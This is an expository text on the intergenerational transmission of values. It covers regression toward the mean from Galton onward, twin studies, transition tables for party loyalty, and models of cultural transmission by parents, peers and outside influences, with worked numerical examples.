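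Grandparents may influence their grandchildren directly. When Tamariz and colleagues held the parents' and friends' scores constant, grandparents still predicted students' scores on environmentalism and health, but not clearly on anything else. However, Stuhler shows that grandparents will have extra predictive power whenever their correlation exceeds the product, whatever the reason. A better test is whether this extra power grows with contact between grandparent and grandchild. Stuhler cites a review of studies of education that found no such systematic pattern. Influence could also run the other way, and Tamariz and colleagues suggest that young people may be changing their elders' minds about the environment.

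Social clustering may also explain some of the extra predictive power that grandparents had on environmentalism and health. On those two topics and religiosity, students' friends often resembled the students' parents and grandparents, with whom they had no obvious connection. Transmission within a family can't explain that resemblance, but a shared neighbourhood, church or ethnic background could.

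A value may also have several parts that families pass on at different rates. If half of it has a parent-child correlation of 0.5 and the other half 0.1, the overall correlation is 0.30. Over two generations, the correlation is the average of 0.25 and 0.01, or 0.13, rather than the 0.09 we would get by squaring 0.30.

Better measurement of the parents would help distinguish these explanations. If a hidden trait is responsible, the grandparents' extra predictive power should shrink as researchers ask the parents more questions, whereas a direct influence should remain. Stuhler reports that in studies of social status, the grandparents' extra predictive power often shrinks a great deal once researchers include both parents. The Australian data are missing 84 of the 446 parents in the 223 families. For now, the grandparents' figures are a good reason not to multiply correlations, but only weak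 evidence of a hidden trait.

### Values that everyone shares

If every parent and child in a town scores 90 for honesty, the scores don't vary, and the correlation formula gives zero divided by zero. The correlation is undefined, even though every family has passed on the value perfectly.

Answers to real surveys always vary somewhat, so a widely shared value will usually have a low parent-child correlation rather than an undefined one. Suppose the true standard deviation of a value is 20 points in a divided town and 5 in a united one. In both towns, the true parent-child correlation is 0.5, and errors in the answers have a standard deviation of 10 points. The reliability is then 0.8 in the divided town and 0.2 in the united one, which lowers the observed correlations to 0.4 and 0.1. The united town has the lower correlation even though the true gap between parent and child averages only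 4 points there, compared with 16 in the divided town.

In the 1965 survey, both generations rated Protestants warmly on average, and this shared warmth may have lowered the parent-child correlation for feelings about them.

To separate shared values from family resemblance, researchers can compare real pairs with random ones, as the Australian study did. Similarity between strangers reflects what the population has in common, and any extra similarity in real pairs is specific to families. In the honest town, both kinds of pair agree perfectly, so the family-specific part is zero even though nothing has been lost.

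Comparing parent-child pairs with pairs of strangers is especially useful when researchers look at several values at once. Suppose one person rates honesty, family, wealth and power at 9, 8, 5 and 2, and a stranger rates them at 8, 9, 4 and 3. The correlation between their lists is 0.93 because both put honesty and family above wealth and power. A parent and child could match this closely without any family influence.

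*Family Influence or Zeitgeist?* (Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,055 real pairs of Chinese parents and children with random pairs. According to a summary by Omnicuris, a medical education site, real pairs were significantly more alike than random ones, so the children's values were not just those of Chinese society at the time. On some values, including achievement and distinction, children entering adulthood showed less family-specific similarity and were closer to the general trend. The summary gives the direction of these differences but not their size, so it doesn't show how much of the similarity was specific to families.

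The psychologist Klaus Boehnke used strangers to measure the general climate of values, or Zeitgeist. As Kashima describes it, he matched each child with three strangers (a father, a mother and another child) and correlated their combined scores with the child's. The combined scores predicted the child's values as well as those of the child's own mother did, and better than those of the father. Combining three people's answers cancels some of their errors, which gives the strangers' scores a slight advantage over a single parent's.

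The Australian study's comparison with reshuffled families also depends on sample size. Reshuffled correlations vary less in larger samples, so the same real correlation stands out more. A correlation of 0.10 would be about 2.9 standard deviations from zero with 835 pairs, the number of mothers in the study, but only about 1 with 96 pairs, the number of paternal grandfathers. A weak result for grandfathers may therefore mean only that few of them took part.

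Random pairs can also help show whether a population has changed, but only with a suitable baseline, because strangers in a divided society often disagree even when its values have not changed. The similarity between a random parent and a random child is therefore most informative when compared with the similarity between two random parents. If the random parent and child typically differ more than the two parents do, the new generation has either moved away from the old one or become more divided.

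## Regression toward the average and the renewal of variation

Children of unusual parents tend to be less unusual than their parents, which alone could make a population's values bunch up around the average over the generations. Children also differ unpredictably from their parents, which alone could make the values scatter. In a stable population, the two tendencies balance.

In *Typical laws of heredity* (1877), Galton asked why successive generations look so alike as groups when children aren't copies of their parents. He pointed out that the hundred tallest men of their day have few children, and those children are mostly shorter than their fathers. Yet the next generation contains the same proportion of giants.

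### A model with one parent

The simplest model gives each child one parent and adds up three parts:

$$\text{child} = \text{average} + b \times (\text{parent} - \text{average}) + \text{fresh variation}$$

Here $b$ is the regression slope, and fresh variation is the part of a child's values that the parent's values do not predict. This part averages zero whatever the parent's score. In a town where the average score is 50 and the slope is 0.3, the children of parents who score 80 average 59 (50 plus 0.3 × 30), and the children of parents who score 20 average 41.

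Regression alone would quickly make everyone alike. It multiplies each family's distance from the average by 0.3, so a standard deviation of 15 points would fall to 4.5 in one generation and to about 1.4 in the next. Fresh variation makes up the loss. Because it is unrelated to the parent's score, its variance simply adds to the variance that comes from the parents. If $s^2$ is the variance of the whole population, the spread stays constant when

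$$s^2 = b^2 s^2 + \text{Var(fresh)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{Var(fresh)} = (1-b^2)\,s^2$$

With a slope of 0.3, new variation has to supply 91 percent of the variance, so in this town it has a standard deviation of 14.3 points. With a slope of 0.59, which matches the correlation for party identification in the 1965 survey, it would have to supply 65 percent.

The table below follows 1,000 families through one generation, assuming that the scores follow a bell curve. The counts are rounded.

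| Parent's score | Parents | Their children who score above 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 80 | 23 | 2 |
| 65 to 80 | 136 | 7 |
| 35 to 65 | 683 | 13 |
| Below 35 | 159 | 1 |

Of the 23 most traditional parents, all of whom are above 80, 21 have a child who is not. But 21 children of other parents are above 80, so the town still has 23 people in that range. A parent above 80 is more than four times as likely as a parent in the middle to have a child above 80, but there are 30 times as many parents in the middle, so most of the children above 80 are theirs.

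The spread also recovers after a disturbance. If a conflict doubled the town's standard deviation to 30 points, and fresh variation stayed the same, the standard deviation would fall to 16.9 in the next generation and 15.2 in the one after. Galton compared regression to a spring, which pulls harder the further it stretches. If instead the whole town came to agree on a score of 50, the standard deviation among its children would already be 14.3.

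With a slope of 1, children would keep all of their parent's deviation from the average and add some of their own, so the spread would grow without limit, as Galton also noted. In this model, a population with weak family resemblance therefore has a more stable spread than one with strong resemblance, provided that new variation keeps arising at the same rate.

Galton had tested the idea on sweet peas, which fertilise themselves and so have only one parent. He sorted the seeds into seven sizes and sent them to friends around Britain, who grew 490 of them. The offspring of large and small seeds varied equally widely around their own averages, and those averages deviated from the overall average by a constant fraction of the parent seeds' deviation. In one of his numerical examples, which fits the model exactly, regression reduces every deviation to four-fifths and the variation within families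 is 6 units. The population's spread then settles at 10, because regression reduces it to 8 and 8² + 6² = 10².

In the later paper *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886), Galton reported that the peas regressed toward a diameter of 15.5 hundredths of an inch, well below the average of the seeds he had bought. The largest parent seeds measured 21 hundredths, and their offspring averaged 17.5. If children regress toward a point other than the population's average, the average will move to that point. The one-parent model keeps the average constant only because it assumes that children regress toward the present average. This assumption doesn't follow from the arithmetic, but it might hold because children learn from the population at large as well as from their parents.

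### Why regression is not convergence

The 1886 paper was mainly about human height. Galton collected the heights of 928 adult children of 205 couples, scaled up the women's heights by 8 percent, and averaged the two parents' heights for each couple. He found that children deviated from the population's average by about two-thirds as much as their parents' average did. In his book *Natural Inheritance*, he put the fraction for a single parent at about one-third, close to the slope of 0.3 in the invented town.

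It is tempting to conclude that people were becoming more alike in height. Galton knew that they weren't, because he had measured the spreads too. Half of the population stood within 1.7 inches of its average, and half of the children of similar parents stood within 1.5 inches of theirs. He combined these figures in a two-parent version of the equation for a constant spread:

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 \times \frac{1.7^2}{2} + 1.5^2 \approx 1.7^2$$

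The left side comes to 2.892 and the right side to 2.890. The equation divides by two because the average of two unrelated parents varies less than a single parent does.

When two generations have the same spread, any correlation below 1 produces regression toward the average, whatever makes the resemblance imperfect. The regression works in both directions. In the invented town, parents who score 80 have children who average 59, and children who score 80 have parents who average 59. Galton thought that regression happened because children inherit partly from remote ancestors, who are average as a group and dilute the parents' contribution. That can't explain why tall sons have fathers who are, on average, shorter than they are, because a son's inheritance has no effect on his father's height.

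Horace Secrist missed this point in *The Triumph of Mediocrity in Business*, which seemed to show companies converging. He grouped firms by their results in the first year of his data, and the group averages drew together over time. The statistician Harold Hotelling pointed out in a 1933 review that the averages would have appeared to move apart if Secrist had grouped the firms by their results in the last year. To demonstrate convergence, Secrist needed to show that the variance among individual firms was falling.

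In a follow-up letter, Hotelling (1934) showed that if the variance among individuals stays constant and their scores in two periods have a correlation of $r$, the variance among the group averages shrinks to $r^2$ times its original value. With a correlation of 0.3, it would fall by 91 percent, even though individuals varied as much as before. Hotelling argued that this is a mathematical result, so business data were not needed to prove it.

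Nearly sixty years later, economists were still making the mistake. In *Do Old Fallacies Ever Die?*, Milton Friedman (1992) discusses a chart of 16 industrialised countries in which those with low productivity in 1950 grew faster over the next three decades. A reviewer had taken the chart as confirmation that the countries were converging. When Friedman plotted growth against productivity in 1979 instead, the relationship disappeared for every country except Japan and the United States. The countries really had converged, but the evidence was the falling spread among them. Friedman, crediting Moses Abramovitz, cautions that a fall in measured spread may only mean that the data have become more accurate.

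The children of very religious parents can be less religious than their parents on average, and the children of very secular parents more religious than theirs, even if the country as a whole has not changed. Finding out whether the country is becoming more moderate would require comparing the spread of religiosity in the two generations.

Party identification in 1965 did narrow from parents to students by this test, since fewer students were strong partisans. On the seven-step scale, the standard deviation was 2.15 steps for parents and 1.94 for students, calculated from the totals Jennings and Niemi published.

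### Blending and genes

The model needs a steady supply of fresh variation, and nineteenth-century biologists had trouble finding one. Many of them believed that offspring were a blend of their parents. If two unrelated parents have scores $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the population's variance is $s^2$, then a blended child has a variance of

$$\text{Var}\left(\frac{x_1+x_2}{2}\right) = \frac{s^2+s^2}{4} = \frac{s^2}{2}$$

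So blending halves the variance in every generation, as *Population genetics* (Iglesias-Ramas, Lipani and Allen, 2024) explains. In a town, a standard deviation of 15 points would fall to 10.6 after one generation and to less than half a point after ten. Fleeming Jenkin, a critic of Darwin, used this argument against natural selection, which can't work unless individuals differ.

The geneticist Ronald Fisher calculated in *The Nature of Inheritance* (1930) that, in a species with blending inheritance, half of the variance would have to be new in each generation, and less than a thousandth of it could be ten generations old. Resemblance between mates would slow the loss, but even with a correlation of 0.5 between them, a quarter of the variance would disappear each generation. Nearly every individual would have to be a mutant in many respects, which was hard to believe.

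Genes solve the problem because they don't blend. When Gregor Mendel crossed red-flowered peas with white-flowered ones, all the offspring had red flowers. When he crossed those offspring with each other, a quarter of the next generation had white flowers again. The white version of the gene had passed through a red-flowered generation intact.

A simple example is a trait set by one gene with two equally common versions, A and B. Each person carries two copies and passes on one at random. People with AB fall midway between those with AA and those with BB. If people choose partners without regard to this gene, a quarter of the population will be AA, half AB and a quarter BB. A quarter of the children of AB couples will be AA and a quarter BB. These children replace the extremes lost when AA and BB parents have only AB children, so the population keeps its proportions.

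A few versions of genes still disappear because their carriers happen to leave no children. Fisher calculated that in a population of $n$ individuals, chance alone would halve the variance in about $1.4n$ generations. For a million individuals, that is about 1.4 million generations, compared with one generation under blending inheritance.

Height depends on very many genes, each with a small effect. *Analysis of the steady solutions of the Fisher's infinitesimal model* (2026) recounts how Fisher's model for such traits, the infinitesimal model, reconciled Galton's observations on height with Mendel's genetics. In the model, the genetic part of the trait varies among children in a bell curve centered on their parents' average. *The infinitesimal model with dominance* (2022) adds that the width of this curve does not depend on the parents' values, as Galton had found in his peas.

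People can pass on values in either way. A child with one strict and one easygoing parent may settle on a compromise, in which case the population loses variety unless something else replaces it, or may take after one parent completely. If every child copied one of two unrelated parents at random, the distribution would stay the same without new variation from outside the family, and the correlation with each parent would be 0.5. Most of the correlations in surveys of values are lower than that, so other influences must also affect children's values.

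### What twins reveal about values

Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016), in *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, tried to separate these influences by studying 399 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11, 388 of their mothers and 249 of their fathers. On a questionnaire, respondents rated from 1 to 6 how similar they were to people with various aims, such as being in charge or helping others. Their answers gave scores on eight values.

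Twins help separate the effects of genes and upbringing because identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins, like a parent and child, share about half of the genes that vary between people. The average correlation across the eight values was 0.36 for identical twins, 0.17 for fraternal twins of the same sex and 0.12 for parents and children. If upbringing alone made families alike, fraternal twins would be as similar as identical ones. Genes alone would make the correlation for fraternal twins about half that for identical twins, which is very close to what the study found.

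Kandler and colleagues then fitted a model that also allowed for similarity between spouses, direct influence from each parent, and surroundings that twins share with each other but not with their parents. The table shows the average results for the eight values, with a correction for unreliable answers in the last column.

| Source of differences between children | Share of variance | Corrected |
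|---|---|---|
| Genes | 26% | 37% |
| Parents' influence | 1% | 1% |
| Overlap of parents' genes and influence | 1% | 2% |
| Other surroundings that twins share | 7% | 10% |
| Influences that twins do not share | 65% | 50% |

They conclude that parents and children have similar values mainly because they have similar genes. This may be too strong for some values, because the table shows shares of variance, which make a modest parental influence look tiny. An effect of 0.10 explains only 1 percent of the variance (0.10 squared) but adds 0.10 to the parent-child correlation. For benevolence, or care for the people around you, the estimates attribute about 0.09 of the mother-child correlation to genes and 0.10 to the mother's influence. The estimate of the mother's influence is statistically weak, so the true value could easily be zero, but it could also be larger. For security, the best model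 had no genetic component. The conclusion is better supported for conformity, achievement, pleasure and excitement, where the best models needed no parental influence.

The study may also miss some of what parents do. If a mother's strictness makes one twin obedient and the other rebellious, the model counts her effect among the influences that twins do not share. The model also cannot detect values that nearly all parents teach, and children and parents in the study both rated power lowest of the eight. The twins were nine years old on average, so most of their lives outside the family were still ahead of them.

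The large share attributed to unshared influences is harder to dispute. Even after correction for unreliable answers, half of the differences between children came from influences that two children of the same age in the same home did not share. Kandler and colleagues suggest different friends and individual experiences as examples. Genes also add new variation, since each child receives a random half of each parent's genes. So even if family resemblance in values were entirely genetic, children would still differ a great deal from their parents.

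### Party loyalty as a transition table

Some values come in categories rather than scores, and then we can follow families with a transition table, which gives the share of children who end up in each position for each parental position. Jennings and Niemi published one for party identification in 1965. (The middle row adds up to slightly less than 100 because of rounding.)

| Parent | Democratic child | Independent child | Republican child |
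|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 65.9% | 26.8% | 7.3% |
| Independent | 29.4% | 53.2% | 17.2% |
| Republican | 12.7% | 36.5% | 50.8% |

Among the parents, 49.4 percent were Democrats, 23.9 percent Independents and 26.7 percent Republicans. To find the share of Democrats among the students, we add up the contributions from the three groups of parents:

$$0.494 \times 65.9 + 0.239 \times 29.4 + 0.267 \times 12.7 \approx 43.0$$

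The same calculation gives 35.7 percent Independents and 21.3 percent Republicans. If the students had children who followed the same table, the shares would be about 42 percent Democrats, 38 percent Independents and 20 percent Republicans. After that the shares would hardly change, because they would be close to the stationary distribution, the set of shares that the table reproduces in every generation. For this table, that distribution is about 41 percent Democrats, 39 percent Independents and 20 percent Republicans.

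Families keep changing category after the share in each category has stabilized. Of 1,000 families at the stationary distribution, about 411 have a Democratic parent. In the next generation, 140 of these families leave the Democrats and 140 others join them. Across all three categories, 42 percent of families change category in every generation.

A family's starting point therefore matters less with each generation. The next table shows the share of Democrats among a Democrat's descendants and among a Republican's.

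| Generations later | Descendants of a Democrat | Descendants of a Republican |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 13% |
| 2 | 52% | 26% |
| 3 | 46% | 33% |
| 4 | 44% | 37% |

The gap shrinks by roughly half each generation, from 53 percentage points to 27, 13 and 6. The population's starting mix also matters less over time. An entirely Republican country would eventually reach 41, 39 and 20 percent too, because the long-run shares depend only on the rates in the table. Democrats end up with twice as many supporters as Republicans because they kept about two-thirds of their children and Republicans only half. Jennings and Niemi attribute that difference to influences outside the family, such as the Democratic majorities of the time.

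This calculation assumes that the rates never change, which is unrealistic for politics. A party that recovers its appeal will keep more of its supporters' children, which will shift the stationary distribution. The table therefore describes where the influences of 1965 were pushing the population, and is not a forecast.

The table also compares 18-year-olds with middle-aged parents. Jennings and Niemi suspected that many students were Independents partly because they lacked their parents' long experience of voting. If those students later chose a party, applying the table to every generation repeats an effect of youth as if it were a change between generations, so 39 percent is probably too high for Independents. The former students also resembled their parents less at 50 than at 18, so a table comparing parents with their adult children might show fewer Independents but more movement between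 the parties.

Finally, the calculation assumes that grandparents make no difference once we know the parent's party. If party loyalty reflects a hidden trait, starting points will fade more slowly than calculated. Stuhler adds that some families may pass on their position more strongly than others, which would also slow the fading. An average rate exaggerates how quickly the most loyal families lose their place.

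### Why independent deviations cancel

Both models treat the average child of a given kind of parent as if it were a certainty. Real children vary, and the population's average stays put only if their individual deviations cancel, as random survey errors do. With $N$ children whose deviations are independent and have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the variances add up to $N\sigma^2$. Dividing the total by $N$ to get the average divides its variance by $N^2$, so

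$$\text{typical wobble of the average} = \sqrt{\frac{N\sigma^2}{N^2}} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

In the invented town, fresh variation typically moves a single child by 14.3 points, the average of 1,000 children by 0.45 points, and the average of a million children by 0.014 points. Blending is the same calculation with $N = 2$, but it averages the two parents within each family and so narrows the differences between people. Calculating the average of many children leaves each child as unusual as before.

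The share of children at each score becomes steadier in the same way as the population grows. We would expect 23 of the town's 1,000 children to score above 80, but in a typical generation the number would be off by about 5, or about a fifth. Among a million children, we would expect 22,750, and the number would be off by about 150, or less than 1 percent.

If each generation regresses toward the average of the one before it, nothing brings the average back after a chance shift, so small shifts can still add up. The typical drift grows with the square root of the number of generations. After 100 generations, the town's average would typically have drifted by 4.5 points, but the average of a population of a million by only 0.14.

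By this reasoning, independent deviations should have left almost no difference between American students as a group and their parents in 1965, since there were millions of each. The average gap in their ratings of social groups was small, at 2.2 points, but sampling error would probably explain only part of it, since the survey included nearly 1,900 pairs. Some of the students' deviations must have had a common cause, and such deviations don't cancel out in a larger population.

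## Influence from adults outside the family

In the one-parent model, a population's average holds steady only if children regress toward the average of their parents' generation. The influence of adults outside the family can explain this regression. A child whose parents never talk about honesty will still meet teachers who punish cheating and neighbours who return lost wallets. On the whole, these adults hold the usual views of their society, so a child who learns from them will probably end up closer to the average than the parents are. A value can therefore survive even when many parents fail to pass it on.

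Institutions often deliberately shape children's values. Schools teach a set curriculum, and churches train clergy to repeat a doctrine. In their work on the economics of religion, Bisin, Carvalho and Verdier (2021) stress how much religious leaders and institutions influence which beliefs spread. Jennings and Niemi attributed much of American students' trust in government in 1965 to civics lessons.

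### Adding other adults to the model

Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman (1973), in *Models for cultural inheritance I. Group mean and within group variation*, assumed that a child's expected score is a weighted average of the parent's score and a "group effect" from everyone else. According to Fogarty, Kandler and colleagues (2024), in *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution*, this was one of two models that founded the field. A slightly longer version adds an influence that doesn't depend on what the population currently values:

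$$\text{child} = b \times \text{parent} + c \times \text{population average} + (1-b-c) \times \text{outside target} + \text{fresh variation}$$

An outside influence, such as a national curriculum or a foreign television channel, pushes every child toward the same score, called the outside target. The weight $b$ is how much a child takes from the parent, and $c$ is how much the child takes from the population at large.

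The population average and the outside target are the same for every family in a generation, so they only add a constant to the children's scores. The regression slope is therefore $b$, and so is the parent-child correlation if the spread stays constant. To find the children's average, we average the equation over all families. With $m$ for the parents' average and $T$ for the target,

$$m_{\text{next}} = (b+c)\,m + (1-b-c)\,T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m_{\text{next}} - T = (b+c)(m - T)$$

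Pairwise similarity depends on $b$, but how well the average persists depends on $b + c$. The table shows four towns that start with an average of 50 and have an outside target of 80.

| Weight on parent ($b$) | Weight on population ($c$) | Weight on target | Parent-child correlation | Average after 1 generation | After 3 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 50 | 50 |
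| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 65 | 76 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 59 | 70 |

The two towns with a correlation of 0.3 have very different futures. Families in the town with a correlation of 0.7 pass on far more than families in those two, yet its average moves 20 points in three generations while the averages in the other two stay the same.

An outside target can also restore a value that a whole generation has lost. Suppose the target is 50 and a war has lowered the average among parents and other adults to 30. If children learn only from their parents and the population, with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, they will also average 30. If half the weight is on the target, as in the third town, the children will average 40 and the grandchildren 45. Neighbours can make up for one family's failure to pass on a value, but when all the adults have lost it, children can recover it only from a source that has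 kept the old standard, such as a school or a scripture.

### Many adults and one child, or one adult and many children

Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's 1981 book, *Cultural Transmission and Evolution*, divided oblique transmission into two kinds. As Tamariz and colleagues summarise the distinction, in many-to-one transmission a community that agrees about religion or politics shapes each young person, which tends to produce uniformity and lasting traditions. In one-to-many transmission, a single teacher or celebrity influences many people, so culture can change quickly as one influential figure replaces another.

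Hewlett, Boyette and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural transmission among hunter-gatherers*, give examples of many-to-one transmission, which they call concerted transmission. When a child in a camp hits another child or refuses to share food, everyone nearby may make sounds of disgust. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, people publicly mock children who don't share. Initiation ceremonies can put pressure on adolescents for months. Someone with a new idea about sharing would have to persuade most of the camp before children stopped hearing the old one. Hewlett and colleagues think concerted transmission helps explain why hunter-gatherers in very different environments have remained so egalitarian, though they add that it needs more systematic study.

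Averaging explains both the uniformity and the slow change. If each child in the invented town listened to 25 randomly chosen adults and took the average of their scores, that average would vary between children by about 3 points (15 divided by the square root of 25). The children would all hear nearly the same message, close to the town's existing average. If they all listened to the same adult, the message would also be the same for every child, but it could easily be 15 points from the town's average.

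Most societies are in between, with a limited number of influential people. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* shows that if only $R$ people can pass on their version of a trait, chance affects the population as if it had only $R$ members. If all 1,000 adults in the town are equally likely to be role models, chance typically moves the average by about 0.5 points in a generation. With 10 role models, chance typically moves the average by about 4.7 points, however many children there are.

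In the extended model, many-to-one influence adds to the weight on the population average, while a single dominant source acts as an outside target. Such a source can keep values stable, as when a church reads out the same text to many people for centuries. But that stability depends on the source staying the same, whereas the quirks of a thousand independent neighbours largely cancel out.

### Copying a random adult

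*The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences* (Bisin and Verdier, 2001) gives the standard model for values that come in categories. Suppose everyone is either religious or secular and each child has one parent. With probability $d$, the child takes on the parent's trait at home. Otherwise the child copies an adult picked at random from the whole population, who may also have the parent's trait.

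Let $q$ be the share of religious parents, and let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the chances that religious and secular parents succeed at home. A religious parent's child is religious with probability $d_1 + (1-d_1)q$, and a secular parent's child with probability $(1-d_2)q$. Weighting these by the shares of the two kinds of parents gives

$$q_{\text{next}} = q\,[d_1 + (1-d_1)q] + (1-q)(1-d_2)\,q = q + q(1-q)(d_1 - d_2)$$

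If both groups have the same $d$, whatever its value from 0 to 1, the last term is zero and the shares never change. The probability that a child is religious is $d$ higher in a religious family than in a secular one, so $d$ is also the parent-child correlation. For example, if 60 percent of parents are religious and $d$ is 0.3, then 72 percent of religious parents' children and 42 percent of secular parents' children are religious, so 60 percent of the new generation is religious.

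The assumption that children copy a whole trait from one adult affects the long-run outcome. Bisin and Verdier's review of later work, *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission* (2023), discusses models in which a child instead blends the parent's score with the society's average. In these models, as with blended inheritance, everyone becomes alike in the long run unless new variation keeps arising.

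The shares do change if one group is better at passing on its trait. If $d$ is 0.5 for religious parents and 0.4 for secular ones, a population that starts evenly divided will be 52.5 percent religious after one generation and 90 percent after about 22. The change would be just as fast with rates of 0.15 and 0.05, because only the difference between them matters. If the rates stay fixed and unequal, the group with the higher rate eventually replaces the other.

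Yet some minorities last for centuries. Bisin and Verdier suggest that minority parents work harder to pass on their traits. They assume that parents care about their children but judge the children's lives by the parents' own preferences, a limitation they call "imperfect empathy". A parent therefore wants a child who shares the parent's trait, and can put time, effort or money into making this more likely, by being with the child or choosing a suitable school or neighbourhood.

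How much this effort achieves depends on what the child would pick up elsewhere. If 90 percent of adults are religious, a religious parent's child who copies a random adult will turn out religious nine times in ten, so teaching at home changes the result only one time in ten. For a secular parent, it changes the result nine times in ten. If the cost of effort rises with its square, the best choice for a parent in group $i$ is

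$$d_i = (1-q_i)\,\Delta_i$$

where $q_i$ is the group's share of the population and $\Delta_i$ measures how much the parent would mind having a child with the other trait. If $\Delta$ is 0.6 for both groups, religious parents choose a $d$ of 0.06 and secular parents choose 0.54. The religious share then falls from 90 to about 86 percent in one generation. It keeps falling until both groups make the same effort, which happens at

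$$q^* = \frac{\Delta_1}{\Delta_1 + \Delta_2}$$

or 50 percent in this case. By then $d$ is 0.3 for everyone, so the parent-child correlation is 0.3.

This mechanism protects diversity, but not the mix a society started with. A country that was 90 percent religious would become evenly divided, and its long-run shares would depend on how strongly each group felt rather than on its history. The mechanism protects diversity only if parents make less effort when society teaches their values for them. If parents instead try harder when their group is large, perhaps because it has better schools, the smaller group can die out.

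Even when parents put less effort into passing on their values, some groups may disappear. The 2023 review describes a model by Wu and Zhang with left, right and centrist groups. If people at each extreme mind having a child at the other extreme at least twice as much as having a centrist child, they try so much harder than centrist parents to pass on their values that the centrist group disappears.

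### Stable populations that learned in different ways

Because so many routes can keep a population stable, stability is weak evidence of which one is at work. Kandler, Wilder and Fortunato (2017) tested this in *Inferring individual-level processes from population-level patterns in cultural evolution*, using simulated populations of 25 to 100 people in five age groups. (Anne Kandler, the lead author, is not the Kandler of the German twin study.) Everyone copied a parent at birth, with occasional errors. For one trait, they did no further copying. For the others, people could later copy someone of their own age, an older person who was not their parent, or anyone at all. No variant of a trait had an advantage over the rest.

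The most common variant held that position longest when people learned only from parents, and next longest when they also learned from older adults. The first result is partly due to the set-up, because people who learn only from parents have no later chance to change. When people copied others often and made many errors, learning from older adults also produced the most uniform populations. Everyone younger can copy the oldest group, so a variant common in that group spreads to all the younger groups.

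A snapshot of a population was a poor guide to how its members had learned. In one setting with a lot of potential for change, the distributions of cultural diversity under parental learning and oblique learning (from adults other than parents) overlapped by 73 percent. Tracking how long the most common variant lasted reduced the overlap to 39 percent, still well above the study's 20 percent limit for telling two routes apart. For traits measured on a continuous scale, the route had no detectable effect on the population average. So if a country's average on some value holds steady for decades, we can't conclude that parents are responsible.

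Learning from parents alone may not keep the distribution of values in a population stable. *Conjugate Distribution Laws in Cultural Evolution via Statistical Learning* (Nakamura, 2021) models traits such as how often a composer uses a certain interval between notes. Each learner estimates the frequency from a limited sample of a master's music, which adds a small random error every generation. If every learner has only one master, the errors accumulate until each line of composers uses the interval either always or never. Even if the population's average stays at 10 percent, a tenth of the lines end up using only that interval and the rest never use it.

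If learners give a small weight $u$ to composers other than their master, the distribution settles into a stable shape after roughly $1/u$ generations. Nakamura simulated 20,000 composers with a $u$ of 2 percent and an outside influence fixed at a frequency of 10 percent. One population started with everybody at 20 percent, and another with people spread evenly from 0 to 60 percent. Both reached the same distribution, centred on 10 percent.

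In the extended model, this corresponds to a $b$ of 0.98, with the remaining weight on an outside target. Over some tens of generations, the outside influence determines where the population ends up. Anyone who studied masters and pupils in pairs would think it negligible, because the two would correlate at about 0.98 once the distribution had settled.

Nakamura also compared the predicted shape with 77 distributions from collections of classical music, Western popular songs and jazz, Japanese pop and Irish folk songs. The predicted shape fitted better than two common alternatives, but only 14 percent of the distributions passed a formal test of fit. Even a good fit would be weak evidence of how composers learned, because other kinds of learning can produce similar shapes.

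### Estimates of separate influences

Studies disagree about whom children learn from, largely because they use different methods. Hewlett and colleagues reanalysed interviews in which Tsimane' adults in Bolivia said how they had acquired dozens of skills. The adults credited their parents with about half of the skills and unrelated adults with 2 or 3 percent. But when researchers watched Aka adolescents in the Central African Republic, parents accounted for 14 percent of the learning observed and unrelated adults for 38 percent. Adults may name the people who are supposed to teach a skill, while observers of adolescents miss what parents taught them as infants. Much of this evidence is about practical skills like hunting, which may spread differently from values.

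In *Like Mother Like Son?*, Cipriani, Giuliano and Jeanne (2007) studied behaviour that is closer to a value. They had 38 parents and 38 of their children, from families in Washington, DC, play a game in groups of four. In each of ten rounds, players received five tokens and chose how many to put into a common fund, which the researchers doubled and divided equally among the group. Players got back only half a token for each one they put in, so selfish players would give nothing.

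Parents gave 2.90 tokens on average and children 2.76, but a parent's generosity did not correlate significantly with the child's. This looks like the reshuffled town, and the researchers suggest that children learn to cooperate from their peers rather than at home. However, the evidence is thin, because with 38 pairs a true correlation of 0.3 would go undetected more than half the time. Players in similar experiments elsewhere also give between a third and two-thirds of their tokens, so the similar averages may reflect how people generally play this game rather than anything this community taught its children.

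The Australian survey of students and their families allows a more direct comparison of parents and friends. Tamariz and colleagues split every score at the average, classing each student, pair of parents and pair of friends as high or low. They then estimated separately how much a student's chance of scoring high rose if the parents scored high and if the friends did.

| | Parents | Friends | High regardless | Low regardless |
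|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religiosity | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Politics (high = right-wing) | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Screen use | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Reading | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.56 |

A student whose parents and friends were all on the secular side had a 10 percent chance of being religious. Religious parents raised this by 42 percentage points and religious friends by 18, so a student with both had a 70 percent chance. The other 30 percent would be secular despite both. Adding this 30 percent to the initial 10 percent gives 0.40, the part of religiosity that neither parents nor friends account for. The same sum (the last two columns added together) is 0.60 for politics and 0.92 for reading.

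For religiosity and politics, this unmeasured remainder is skewed in one direction. If half of the parents and half of the friends were right-wing, only 34 percent of students would be right-wing (0.14 plus half of 0.40). Something else was making students more left-wing than the people around them, which is the effect an outside target would have. It could have been the university or the media, but also their age or the kind of young person who enrols.

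The estimates are rough, partly because splitting scores at the average puts mildly religious and devout families in the same group. They also don't always match the raw counts closely. For environmentalism, the estimated effect of parents is 22 percentage points, compared with about 13 to 17 from the counts. An analysis of the full scores gave similar results for the two main topics. With parents and friends considered together, the standardised effects on religiosity were 0.52 for parents and 0.27 for friends, and on politics they were 0.31 and 0.30. Parents and friends together explained 44 percent of the variance in religiosity and 21 percent in politics.

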